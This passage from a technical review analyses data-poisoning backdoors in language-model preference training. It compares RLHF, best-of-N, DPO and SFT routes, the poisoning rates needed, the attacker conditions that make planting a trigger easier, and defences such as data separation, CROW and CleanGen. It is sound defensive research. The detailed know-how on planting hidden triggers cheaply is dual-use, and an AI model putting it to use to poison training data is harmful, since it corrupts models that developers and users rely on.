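Accuracy doesn't measure how strongly the reward model prefers one response over another. As the poisoning rate rose, the trigger also reversed the model's ranking of the pairs it had been most confident about, and harmful responses outscored the alternatives by larger margins. The choice of trigger and the size of the reward model made little difference.

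### A chat model that resists

Rando and Tramèr then ran PPO on both sizes of chat model, using only the 7B reward models to save computing time. They tested the resulting models on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the responses with a clean reward model. They removed the trigger before scoring, so any difference in score had to come from the response.

The backdoor appeared in chat models of both sizes at a poisoning rate of 5% and became stronger at 10%. It did not appear at 4%, although the reward model misranked triggered pairs almost as often as at 5%. The misranking rate is therefore a poor guide to how the chat model will behave. The 5% threshold is somewhat approximate, since Rando and Tramèr did not measure an attack success rate.

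A poisoning rate of 3% was enough in two variations. One was to run PPO for two epochs (passes through the data) instead of one, which produced a weaker backdoor than 5% did in a single epoch. The other was to poison only prompts about one harmful topic, which produced a backdoor that worked well on that topic but carried over poorly to others.

Rando and Tramèr take the two-epoch result as a sign that the share of poisoned pairs matters more than their number. Two epochs at 3% expose the chat model to about 2,550 triggered prompts, compared with 2,130 in one epoch at 5%, but the backdoor was weaker. However, the reward model trained at 3% was also less corrupt, with an accuracy of 38.2% on triggered pairs compared with 28.2% at 5%, which could also explain the weaker backdoor.

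Some theory also suggests this. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses attackers who add pairs to an existing preference dataset. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), such an attacker must add pairs in proportion to the dataset's size. Preference data would then be quite unlike pretraining and SFT data, where Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of examples is enough. However, the 2025 paper assumes much simpler models than neural networks and leaves swapped labels to future work. Its result may also not hold for backdoors. An attacker who wants to change a model's general behaviour has to outweigh the clean data, but a backdoor attacker may not have to, because clean data contain no triggered prompts. An experiment could test this by fixing the number of swapped pairs and varying the number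 of clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did for SFT.

### Why PPO passes on so little

In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, PPO reuses the prompts from the preference data, so at a poisoning rate of 5% only one prompt in twenty contains the trigger. The reward model still favours harmless answers to the other nineteen. Because the language model uses the same weights for every prompt, training on those nineteen also pushes it towards harmless answers to triggered prompts, unless it learns to treat the trigger as an exception.

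The attacker also depends on the chat model to write the harmful answers that PPO rewards. At a 5% poisoning rate, there are roughly 2,130 triggered prompts. If the model answers 1% of them harmfully, and PPO samples one response per prompt in a single epoch, there are about 21 harmful answers to reinforce. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, there are about two.

Rare responses also give PPO less to work with. Take a triggered prompt on which the chat model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$ and a safe one otherwise, and let $\Delta$ be the number of points by which the reward model prefers the harmful answer. The average reward is then $p\Delta$ plus a constant. If $s$ is the log-odds of the harmful answer, the quantity that training adjusts, the average reward rises with $s$ at the rate

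$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{ds} = p(1-p)\,\Delta, \qquad s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This slope is $0.25\,\Delta$ when both answers are equally likely and about $0.01\,\Delta$ when the harmful one has a probability of 1%. The same corrupted reward model therefore pushes a chat model that rarely gives the harmful answer about 25 times more weakly than one that gives both answers equally often. The KL penalty makes the backdoor even harder to plant.

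Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a more general result. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the responses that a language model is likely to write, which in the example above is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. The time that training needs to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

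Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a language model slowly. Razin and colleagues did not study backdoors, but by the same reasoning, a reward model that ranks every triggered pair wrongly could still be slow to instil the backdoor. They also proved that a reward model can work well for one language model and badly for another, so a poisoned reward model might corrupt one developer's chat model and leave another's almost unchanged.

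Rando and Tramèr suggest instead that RLHF may tolerate poisoned labels because it already has to cope with many wrong labels, as annotators often disagree. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because their reward models learned the false labels from very little data. Most of the resistance appeared later, during PPO. Their experiments do not show which obstacle matters most at that stage, since a higher poisoning rate increases both the number of triggered prompts and the size of $\Delta$.

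### SFT on the same data

Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models on the poisoned data with SFT alone, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, which had been enough to plant the backdoor with RLHF. These models did not misbehave on unseen prompts containing the trigger, but the RLHF models did, even on topics missing from their training data. They conclude that RLHF made the backdoor generalize.

This may be true of their data, but SFT can plant a general backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues needed only 90 poisoned SFT examples for an attack success rate above 90% on harmful requests unseen in training. The results probably differ because of the responses used for training. Sanderson and colleagues' attacker supplied complete harmful answers, while Rando and Tramèr's SFT models learned from whichever response the original annotators had rejected. In some of Anthropic's pairs, neither response gives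 any real help with the harmful request.

A model learns little from a mildly bad answer if it is only trained to copy it. A reward model is trained on that answer paired with a better one, so it can learn what makes an answer worse, and PPO can then train the chat model to produce worse answers than any in the dataset. If this is right, RLHF is most useful to an attacker who can choose labels but cannot write responses.

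### Shared prompts and other limits

The result depends most on reusing prompts, a practice Rando and Tramèr took from Anthropic's published description of its training. They did not test the attack with fresh prompts in PPO.

The main runs also had poison in the SFT data, which Rando and Tramèr say they left in for simplicity. By the argument above, this could matter a great deal, because it may raise the probability $p$ of a harmful answer before PPO begins. They say in a footnote that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but give no figures. The closest replication on newer models casts doubt on that claim. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 5% of the same preference data and nothing else, and the attack success rate of their Qwen3 model stayed near zero. It is safer to read Rando and Tramèr's 5% as a threshold for poisoning the SFT and preference data together.

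The experiment could also make the attack look harder than it is, because the responses in Anthropic's dataset came from other language models and the simulated annotator could not tailor prompts to the model under attack. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checks the labels, which favours the attacker, but still considered a poisoning rate of 5% possibly impractical. In a dataset of this size, that rate would mean swapping more than 2,100 pairs.

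PPO was unstable, so Rando and Tramèr had to adjust its settings and add garbled text to the reward model's training data as examples of responses to avoid. The average harmlessness score on clean prompts did not change as the poisoning rate rose. In the sample responses at a 10% rate, however, both chat models answered several harmful prompts that lacked the trigger with only a row of dots. Such answers are harmless, but a developer would notice them quickly.

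Rando and Tramèr released their poisoned models for further research, and participants in a later competition had to find the triggers in five such models.

### Best-of-Venom: selection instead of PPO

Another early experiment had much more success against the language model. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a particular company or group, always favourably or always unfavourably. Their attack has no trigger, so it is not strictly a backdoor, but it also depends on transferring a behaviour from a reward model to a language model.

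Their attacker can also do more than Rando and Tramèr's annotator. It adds new preference pairs with responses written for the purpose, and some of these responses enter the SFT data as well. The team poisoned two datasets:

| Dataset | Preference pairs | Poison added to the preference data | Poison added to the SFT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers from Reddit | 349,000 | 1% (3,500 pairs) | 5.1% |
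| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 44,000 | 4.6% (2,000 pairs) | 2.3% |

The language model was an 11-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5, an older Google model, and the reward model was a 3-billion-parameter version. Baumgärtner and colleagues used best-of-N training instead of PPO. In each of three rounds, the language model generated 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the researchers used SFT to train the language model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

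Best-of-N gives a rare response many more chances. If the language model produces the attacker's kind of response with probability $p$, then the probability of at least one among 32 samples is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

This is 28% for $p$ = 1% and 81% for $p$ = 5%. A reward model that always chose such a response could therefore turn a habit found in one answer out of twenty into one found in most of the training examples for the next round.

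The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, which covered six companies and groups, two attitudes (favourable and unfavourable) and two datasets. In ten of the twelve favourable cases, the model produced the intended mention for at least 95% of test prompts. Unfavourable mentions were harder to plant, and in five cases they appeared for at most 3% of prompts.

These rates are not directly comparable with an ordinary attack success rate. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted a case as a success if the mentions the attacker wanted increased over the rounds and reached at least 10%. They also counted only the top-ranked response to each test prompt. A user who receives a single unranked response might see the behaviour less often.

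Across the 24 cases, the attack worked whenever the SFT model already produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its samples. With one exception, it failed when the reward model preferred the attacker's response to the original good one in fewer than 82.8% of test pairs. These thresholds may not hold elsewhere, because the cases differed in several ways. They do fit the argument that a reward model mostly amplifies what the language model already does.

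### Newer reward models

Both experiments used models now several generations old. More recent work supports the finding that reward models are easy to corrupt, though most of it does not involve a trigger.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, further trained two strong open reward models on 1,000 preference pairs whose labels favoured harmful medical advice. They used the same pairs to train the chat models from which the reward models had been built, once with SFT and once with DPO. The table shows how often each model preferred the harmful response on a test set of 799 new pairs from eight fields, including law, finance and home safety.

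| Model family | Original chat model | Chat model after SFT | Chat model after DPO | Reward model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |

Before they were corrupted, the reward models almost never preferred the harmful response, so they also changed the most. The comparison is inexact because Puri and Prakash had to infer a chat model's preference from the probability it gives each response. On a standard benchmark, the corrupted Llama reward model lost only 5.3 points and still scored higher than the uncorrupted Qwen one.

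The Llama reward model originally scored the sound response 37 points higher on average, but after training it scored the harmful one only 2.6 points higher. Training it to prefer polite answers, with no harmful advice involved, shrank the gap almost as much. A small gap means a small $\Delta$, which has a weak effect during reinforcement learning unless the developer rescales the scores first, as many do. Puri and Prakash did not train a language model with their corrupted reward models, and they describe the danger to such a model as inferred.

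In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) considered a different attacker, who runs the software others use for RLHF and swaps labels on one topic. When they swapped every label in pairs involving hate speech, a small reward model's overall accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1%. They report that PPO then steered language models towards the unwanted behaviour on that topic. However, their reward models were much smaller and older than Llama 2, and the attack used no trigger.

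A similar gap between preferring a response and producing it appeared in a DPO experiment, which used no reward model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs, using a topic as the trigger. The models learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but the attack success rate on new prompts was only 30% for Pythia and 7% for Qwen.

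### Keeping the training data separate

If the attack needs both a corrupted reward model and a language model that already tends to misbehave, a developer can try to keep any one attacker from tampering with both. Baumgärtner and colleagues propose getting the SFT data and the reward-model data from different sources, or at least using a trusted source for the reward model. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour to do this.

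The paper's evidence for this is indirect. A clean reward model re-ranked responses from language models that had already gone through the fully poisoned training. After SFT and the first round of best-of-N, the clean reward model seldom chose the attacker's responses, even though the poisoned one preferred them. Once most of the responses contained the mention the attacker wanted, the clean reward model chose those too, because there were few others.

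The experiment did not train a language model on the clean reward model's choices, so it shows what a clean reward model would select but not what three rounds of training on those selections would produce. The result is encouraging for separation from the start, but it suggests that a clean reward model offers little protection once the language model misbehaves most of the time.

A developer can also use different prompts for preference data and PPO, which would remove the assumption that Rando and Tramèr's attack depends on. This has little downside if there are enough prompts. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, for instance, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) divided data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange into separate parts for SFT, the reward model and reinforcement learning.

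Such a split separates the examples but not their sources, so someone who posts enough poisoned material on the site could get it into all three parts. The same problem arises when a developer collects prompts and ratings from chatbot users, since an attacker can submit triggered prompts repeatedly and some will end up in each dataset. To be effective, the split has to keep all of a contributor's data in the same part.

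Downloading a ready-made reward model means that its training data and the later prompts come from different sources, but it also lets the model's publisher control all of that training data. DPO has no later set of prompts to keep clean.

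## A backdoor planted through direct preference optimisation

DPO trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, so a swapped label does not have to pass through a reward model and PPO first. One would therefore expect an attack to need fewer poisoned pairs. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs is enough for DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO. However, the 0.5% figure assumes that the attacker carefully selects which pairs to poison. With randomly chosen pairs, DPO was no easier to attack than PPO, and in the clearest comparison with SFT, DPO was much harder to attack.

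### The claim that 0.5% is enough

Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same preference pairs and kind of poison as Rando and Tramèr. They trained three open models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma) with SFT and then DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, and tested them on 200 prompts.

Like Rando and Tramèr, they report scores from a clean reward model, with and without the trigger, rather than an attack success rate. The table shows the difference between the two scores after five epochs of DPO. A higher number means the trigger made the responses more harmful.

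| Poisoned share of preference pairs | Llama 2, random | Llama 2, selected | Mistral, random | Mistral, selected | Gemma, random | Gemma, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

At 0.5%, random poison had almost no effect on any of the models. Selected poison at the same rate had a clear effect, but on Mistral and Gemma it was only about half that of random poison at 4%. The two were closest on Llama 2, where GPT-4, rating harmfulness from 1 to 5, gave an average of 3.42 with 0.5% selected poison and 3.43 with 4% random poison.

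Even for Llama 2, this took five epochs. After two epochs, GPT-4's rating was 2.09 with 0.5% selected poison, hardly more than the 1.99 with random poison. Selection also made no difference on Mistral after two epochs, but it already did on Gemma.

The headline comparison with PPO is uneven because it sets a well-informed attacker on DPO against a less informed one on PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues took the PPO threshold from Rando and Tramèr, whose attacker poisoned random pairs and whose main runs used a single epoch of PPO. A longer version of the paper, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025), includes a fairer test. Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned a random 10% of the pairs and trained for two epochs in total with each method, either two of DPO or one for the reward model and one for PPO. The results were similar, and they conclude that random poisoning starts to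 work at around 4–5% with either method.

There is still some evidence that DPO is more vulnerable to poisoning than PPO. Choosing which pairs to poison greatly helped the attack on DPO, whereas Rando and Tramèr gained nothing from choosing them by a related criterion for PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning hinder the attacker. But choosing pairs this way requires the attacker to know the dataset and the model in advance, which a single dishonest annotator normally would not. The chosen pairs also differed between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of the top 0.5%, while Llama 2's pairs hardly overlapped with the others.

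Pathmanathan and colleagues also swapped labels without adding a trigger, to make Mistral more harmful on all prompts. This required far more poisoned data than the backdoor, about 50% of the pairs when chosen at random and 25% when chosen selectively. The difference supports the suggestion that a backdoor attacker does not have to outweigh the clean data.

The backdoor was also stronger when the developer trained for more epochs or used a lower $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference model. Three outlier detection methods borrowed from image classification, based on the model's internal representations, its gradients and its loss, missed most of the randomly chosen poisoned examples.

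### Why the loss exposes DPO

DPO should be easier to attack than PPO, which needs the language model to generate the harmful response itself. In DPO, the response is already in the dataset, so it does not matter how rarely the model would have written it.

Take again a model with only two possible answers to a triggered prompt, where $s$ is the log-odds of the harmful one. PPO's push on $s$ almost vanishes when that answer is rare. With DPO, a swapped pair pushes $s$ upwards at the rate

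$$-\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{ds} = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,(s - s_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the log-odds under the reference model. Training starts at $s = s_{\text{ref}}$, so the initial push is $\beta/2$, however rare the harmful answer is.

### Why a learned preference may not change the output

The DPO loss depends only on the two responses in each pair. It falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Both can become less likely because a real model can give many other responses. If only two were possible, making one less likely would make the other more likely.

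Take $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose that after training the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is −2 for the preferred response and −40 for the other. The loss then scores the pair at

$$\sigma\big(0.1 \times (-2) - 0.1 \times (-40)\big) = \sigma(3.8) \approx 0.98.$$

By this measure, the model has learned the preference almost perfectly. Yet the preferred response is now only about 14% ($e^{-2}$) as likely as before. The lost probability has moved to other responses, which might include an ordinary refusal in different words.

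The log-ratio is a sum over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a response, so −40 is less extreme than it looks. In a 100-token response, it means each token became about a third less likely on average. For a preferred response of the same length, −2 means each token became about 2% less likely on average.

Many other outcomes give exactly the same loss, because adding the same number to both log-ratios leaves the gap unchanged:

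| Log-ratio of the preferred response | Log-ratio of the other response | Score of the pair | Probability of the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −28 | 0.98 | rises about 22,000-fold |
| 0 | −38 | 0.98 | stays the same |
| −2 | −40 | 0.98 | falls to 14% of its old value |
| −10 | −48 | 0.98 | falls to 0.005% of its old value |

The attacker wants the result in the first row, but the loss is just as low in the last. Once the pair scores 0.98, its weight in training has also fallen from 0.5 to 0.02, so it does little to change the model further. SFT avoids this problem because its loss depends on the probability of the response itself. Under that loss, the third row would be 2 points worse than the start.

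DPO can therefore help an attacker by pushing the model towards a response it would never have written by itself, but it can also satisfy the poisoned pairs without making that response common. An attacker who also poisons the SFT data may avoid this problem, because the model is then already likely to give the unwanted response when DPO starts.

### A test on new prompts

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* contains the most direct evidence of this gap. Its DPO experiment started from two public models that had already gone through SFT, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both were then trained with DPO for one epoch on Anthropic's preference data. In the poisoned tenth of the pairs, the preferred response took a negative view of the trigger topic, and the rejected response gave similar information without the negative view.

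| Measure | Pythia, before DPO | Pythia, after DPO | Qwen2.5, before DPO | Qwen2.5, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs in which the model finds the attacker's response more likely | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| Attack success rate on new prompts | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Helpfulness score on clean prompts | 39.4% | 40.4% | 58.2% | 76.5% |

The first row compares the model's own probabilities for the two responses, without dividing by those of the reference model. A response can become much more probable than it was under the reference model and still be less probable than the other response, so the first row shows that DPO reversed the order in nearly every pair.

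Weak training is not a good explanation for the low attack success rate either, at least for Qwen. Its helpfulness score rose by 18 points, so it learned a lot from the clean pairs in the same run.

The figures are consistent with the argument about the loss but do not prove it. The preference was measured on training pairs and the behaviour on new prompts, so the models may have memorised the pairs. Separating the two explanations would require measuring the preference on new pairs, or checking whether the attacker's responses became more or less likely in absolute terms. The paper presents DPO's relative objective only as a possible explanation, and each configuration was run once.

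In the same paper, backdoors planted through SFT had attack success rates of 82–100% at poisoning rates of 2–10%. Those experiments used different models from the DPO experiments and mostly targeted easier behaviours, such as choosing a fixed label, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the training method alone.

### PoisonBench: 22 models

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether some models resist poisoned preference data better than others. They ran two attacks on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Both attacks poisoned only the pairs used for DPO and left the SFT data clean.

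The first attack made the model mention a particular name or subject, such as Tesla or Starbucks, when the trigger was present. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of Anthropic's full preference dataset, or about 4,800 of 160,800 pairs. They report how much more often the poisoned model mentioned the target in triggered responses than a clean model did. Clean models almost never mentioned it, so this increase is close to an ordinary attack success rate.

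Averaged over four targets, the rate ranged from 0.7% to 81.9%. It did not depend on size in any consistent way:

| Model family | Smallest model tested | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Yi 1.5 | 2.3% (6B) | 0.7% (9B) |
| Gemma 2 | 10.6% (2B) | 8.9% (9B) |
| Llama 2 | 66.9% (7B) | 12.0% (13B) |
| OLMo | 9.7% (1B) | 15.0% (7B) |
| Qwen 1.5 | 36.8% (4B) | 81.9% (14B) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 8.0% (0.5B) | 54.0% (32B) |

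The trend could reverse even within a model family. Qwen 2.5 was most vulnerable at 14 billion parameters, with a rate of 78.3%. These rates are averages across targets, and results for individual targets differed widely. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 mentioned Tesla in 4% of triggered responses and Starbucks in 95%.

The choice of trigger mattered just as much. With Tesla as the target, eight triggers gave rates from 5% to 97% on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. A single rate for DPO therefore means little unless the experiment varied the trigger. This variation also makes the comparison of sizes less informative, since the main runs all used the same trigger.

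In the second attack, Fu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, so that the trigger made the model less helpful, less truthful, less honest or worse at following instructions. As with the 0.5% result, they selected the pairs instead of drawing them at random. On a 100-point scale scored by a clean reward model, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, but honesty never fell by more than 12. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average drop over all four qualities grew steadily with model size, from 16 points to 33.

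These backdoors did not always require the exact trigger. Paraphrases of it lowered Llama 3's helpfulness by 2 to 19 points, compared with 48 for the exact trigger. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues used certain years as triggers, much as in *Sleeper Agents*. Llama 3's helpfulness fell from 63 to about 27 in the trigger years, and it was almost as low in two later years that had not appeared in training. The model had apparently learned a cutoff year from preference pairs alone.

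#### How success grows with the poisoning rate

Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for the first attack from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rises roughly in a straight line. For Llama 3 and Tesla, the fit is

$$\ln f \approx 143\,r - 7.4,$$

where $r$ is the poisoned share of the preference pairs and $f$ the share of triggered responses that mention the name. They conclude that even a small amount of poison can change a model's behaviour dramatically. Their own formula suggests otherwise for this case. It gives a frequency of 0.06% without poison, 0.25% at a poisoning rate of 1%, about 4.5% at 3% and 78% at 5%. Most of the effect comes from the last few percentage points.

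The formula cannot hold everywhere, because for another target the fitted line passes 100% at a poisoning rate of 2.7%. The experiment also does not show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the dataset, because the dataset stayed the same size and the two rose together.

#### Other ways of learning from preferences

DPO has many variants, which use the same kind of preference pairs with a different loss. Fu and colleagues compared five methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using an attack that lowered helpfulness or harmlessness. The average drop was 30.0 points for DPO, 28.6 for rDPO, 28.4 for SLiC-HF, 27.6 for SimPO and 22.7 for IPO.

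IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two responses, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Fu and colleagues think the fixed target helps IPO avoid overfitting to the poison. But IPO also changed the model's scores more on prompts without the trigger, by an average of 12 points compared with 6.5 for DPO, so its advantage is less clear. rDPO, designed to tolerate wrong labels, hardly helped.

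SLiC-HF adds a supervised fine-tuning term that directly rewards the preferred response. According to the argument about the loss, this term should have made the attack stronger, but it did not. However, this attack is a poor test of the argument because the model only had to give worse answers, not any particular answer.

### The same backdoor by SFT and by DPO

In two papers, researchers planted the same backdoors through both routes, but their results differ on which works better. Fu and colleagues repeated their first attack at the SFT stage on three models. The table shows the average rate over the four targets.

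| Model | Poison in the SFT data | Poison in the DPO data |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 86.4% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 95.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 1.5, 14B | 96.7% | 81.9% |

All three models were highly vulnerable to backdoors planted through SFT, but their vulnerability to those planted through DPO varied widely. Phi-2's resistance to poisoned preference data is therefore not evidence that it would resist backdoors in general.

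The loophole in the DPO loss could explain part of this gap, and the pairs themselves could explain another part. A reward model scored the preferred response higher on average, even with the name added. A model trained with DPO could therefore rank many of the poisoned pairs correctly without learning to mention the name, whereas SFT trained the model to reproduce the whole response, including the name.

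Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. They assumed that the attacker is the model's builder, who can poison any amount of the training data. They trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to speak negatively about a politician, a company or a political issue, with the topic as the trigger. Poisoned examples made up 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the SFT or DPO data. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each response from 0 to 1.

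The table gives averages over the three topics and four poisoning rates, for the simpler of two versions of the training data. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores about 0.25.

| Measure | Original model | Backdoor by SFT | Backdoor by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity on the topic | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Highest negativity in any run | – | 0.58 | 0.61 |
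| MMLU score | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

DPO seems to have worked better than SFT, but it also did more damage to the model's general ability. The most negative DPO model, trained at a poisoning rate of 5%, scored only 0.21 on MMLU, which is no better than guessing. Two more DPO models on the same topic scored 0.23 and 0.19. Without these three runs and their SFT counterparts, the gap in negativity narrows to 0.24 for DPO against 0.20 for SFT.

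The low value of $\beta$ may have contributed to the damage. Das and colleagues set it to 0.01, a tenth of the value that Pathmanathan and colleagues used. At 0.01, a pair with log-ratios of −2 and −40 would score only $\sigma(0.38)$, or 0.59. To reach 0.98, the model would have to widen the gap between the log-ratios from 38 to 380, a much larger change to its behaviour.

With SFT, average negativity stayed between 0.13 and 0.15 at poisoning rates of 5%, 33% and 50%, practically the same as without a backdoor. It jumped to 0.42 only when the whole dataset was poisoned. Other researchers have planted SFT backdoors with far less poisoned data, so this odd result probably reflects this set-up more than a weakness of SFT.

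At a poisoning rate of 100%, the training data has no clean examples to teach the model to behave normally on other topics. Das and colleagues measured negativity only on the chosen topic and checked everything else only with MMLU. A model that had become more negative about every topic would therefore look the same in their results as one with a backdoor.

Neither SFT nor DPO could make the model more positive about a topic. Average negativity was 0.13 after SFT and 0.15 after DPO, so DPO if anything had the reverse effect. Das and colleagues point out that the original model already spoke favourably of these topics, which leaves little difference between the preferred and rejected responses for DPO to learn from.

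The *PoisonBench* comparison is the better of the two for understanding data poisoning by outsiders. It used a low poisoning rate and counted mentions of a name, which requires less judgement than rating tone. It also tested the models without the trigger.

### Defences tried on these backdoors

Das and colleagues are more informative about defences because they applied the same two, CROW and CleanGen, to backdoors from both routes. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activations change more smoothly between layers, on the theory that triggers disrupt this smoothness. At run time, CleanGen compares the suspect model's word probabilities with those of a clean reference model and replaces words to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability.

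| State of the model | Negativity, SFT backdoor | Negativity, DPO backdoor | MMLU, SFT backdoor | MMLU, DPO backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| After CROW | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| With CleanGen | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.44–0.47 |

Both defences brought negativity close to the original model's 0.13 for both SFT and DPO backdoors. CROW was slightly less effective against the DPO backdoors. It reduced negativity from 0.58 to 0.10 for the strongest SFT backdoor and from 0.61 to 0.20 for the strongest DPO backdoor. But CROW also removed much of the models' general knowledge, and a defender would be unlikely to accept a fall in MMLU score from 0.46 to 0.3.

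CleanGen caused no such loss, but it had an unusually good reference model, the original Llama 2 from which Das and colleagues had built the backdoored models. A defender who had that model could use it instead of the backdoored one. CleanGen also keeps two models in memory, which doubles the memory needed.

A third attack in the same paper suggests that the training route is not the main factor in whether CROW works. This attack also used SFT on the same topics, but the training responses came from a different model. Average negativity was 0.37 before CROW and 0.39 after it. CROW removed one kind of SFT backdoor and most of the DPO ones, but did not weaken this other kind of SFT backdoor. Researchers who test a defence on only one attack per route can easily mistake a difference between attacks for a difference between routes.

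Fu and colleagues tested other defences only on DPO backdoors. Two kinds of further training almost completely removed the name-dropping. On Llama 3, mentions of the most frequent target fell from 7,397 in 8,552 triggered responses to 18 with the first method and none with the second. A clean model produced 36. However, the first method requires the trigger and the second requires the poisoned data, and a defender normally has neither.

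Filtering the preference data by how well responses followed instructions reduced the drop in Llama 3's helpfulness under the attack on helpfulness from 48 points to 8, but it kept only the best-scoring tenth of the pairs. Screening the finished model's responses with Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, made almost no difference, because an answer can be unhelpful without being unsafe.

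## Poison in two stages of one pipeline

Most of the experiments so far tested a single preference-training stage. Developers run several stages in a row with data from different sources, so an attacker may be able to poison more than one. Sanderson and colleagues tested such pipelines in June 2026. Clean DPO or PPO brought the attack success rate of their SFT backdoors close to zero, but when the preference data contained poison with the same trigger, most of the finished models had a strong backdoor. With PPO, this happened even with poison that had almost no effect in either stage alone.

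### The set-up

Sanderson and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models (1.7B, 4B and 8B). They began with SFT on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. To poison a refusal example, they added the trigger to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. They then ran one epoch of DPO, one of PPO, or DPO followed by PPO, on the Anthropic preference pairs that Rando and Tramèr had used. To poison a pair, they added the trigger and swapped the labels.

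The test used 250 new harmful requests, with and without the trigger. They came from the same collection as the refusal examples, so the test favoured the SFT backdoor. With 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples poisoned, the models complied with more than 90% of triggered requests after SFT.

### SFT followed by DPO

After clean DPO, the attack success rate was near zero for every model. On Qwen3 1.7B it was 0% even when the SFT data contained 180 poisoned examples. A clean reward model also scored the responses to triggered and untriggered prompts about the same.

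Poison in the DPO data changed the outcome. These are the results for Qwen3 1.7B:

| Poisoned share of refusal examples (SFT) | Poisoned share of preference pairs (DPO) | Poisoned items | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | up to 180 examples | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | about 640 pairs | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | about 850 pairs | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | about 22 examples and 425 pairs | 100% |
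| 2% | 0.5% | 90 examples and about 210 pairs | 60.8% |

The item counts assume that the experiment used all of the roughly 42,500 pairs in the dataset.

The split attack, which poisoned 0.5% of the SFT data and 1% of the DPO data, used about 30% fewer poisoned items than the attack that poisoned 1.5% of the DPO data alone. Sanderson and colleagues count both as the same total budget, so the case for splitting is stronger than their comparison suggests.

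Another of their comparisons is weaker when measured in poisoned items. The attack in the last row, with 60.8% success, used about 300 poisoned items and only half as many swapped pairs as the split attack, which reached 100% with nearly 450 items. They describe the last row as having the greater total budget, 2.5% instead of 1.5%, but its lower success may reflect the smaller amount of poison. The comparison therefore doesn't show that poison in the SFT stage is wasted.

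The difference between 92.8% and 100% is 18 of the 250 test prompts, which another training run might change. The number of swapped pairs each attack needed for complete success is more informative. At the rates tested, it was 850 without SFT poison and 425 with it, so about 22 poisoned SFT examples replaced about 425 pairs. SFT poison alone left an attack success rate of 0%, so if the effects of the two stages simply added, it would have produced no gain. Sanderson and colleagues therefore use the term loosely when they call the two contributions additive.

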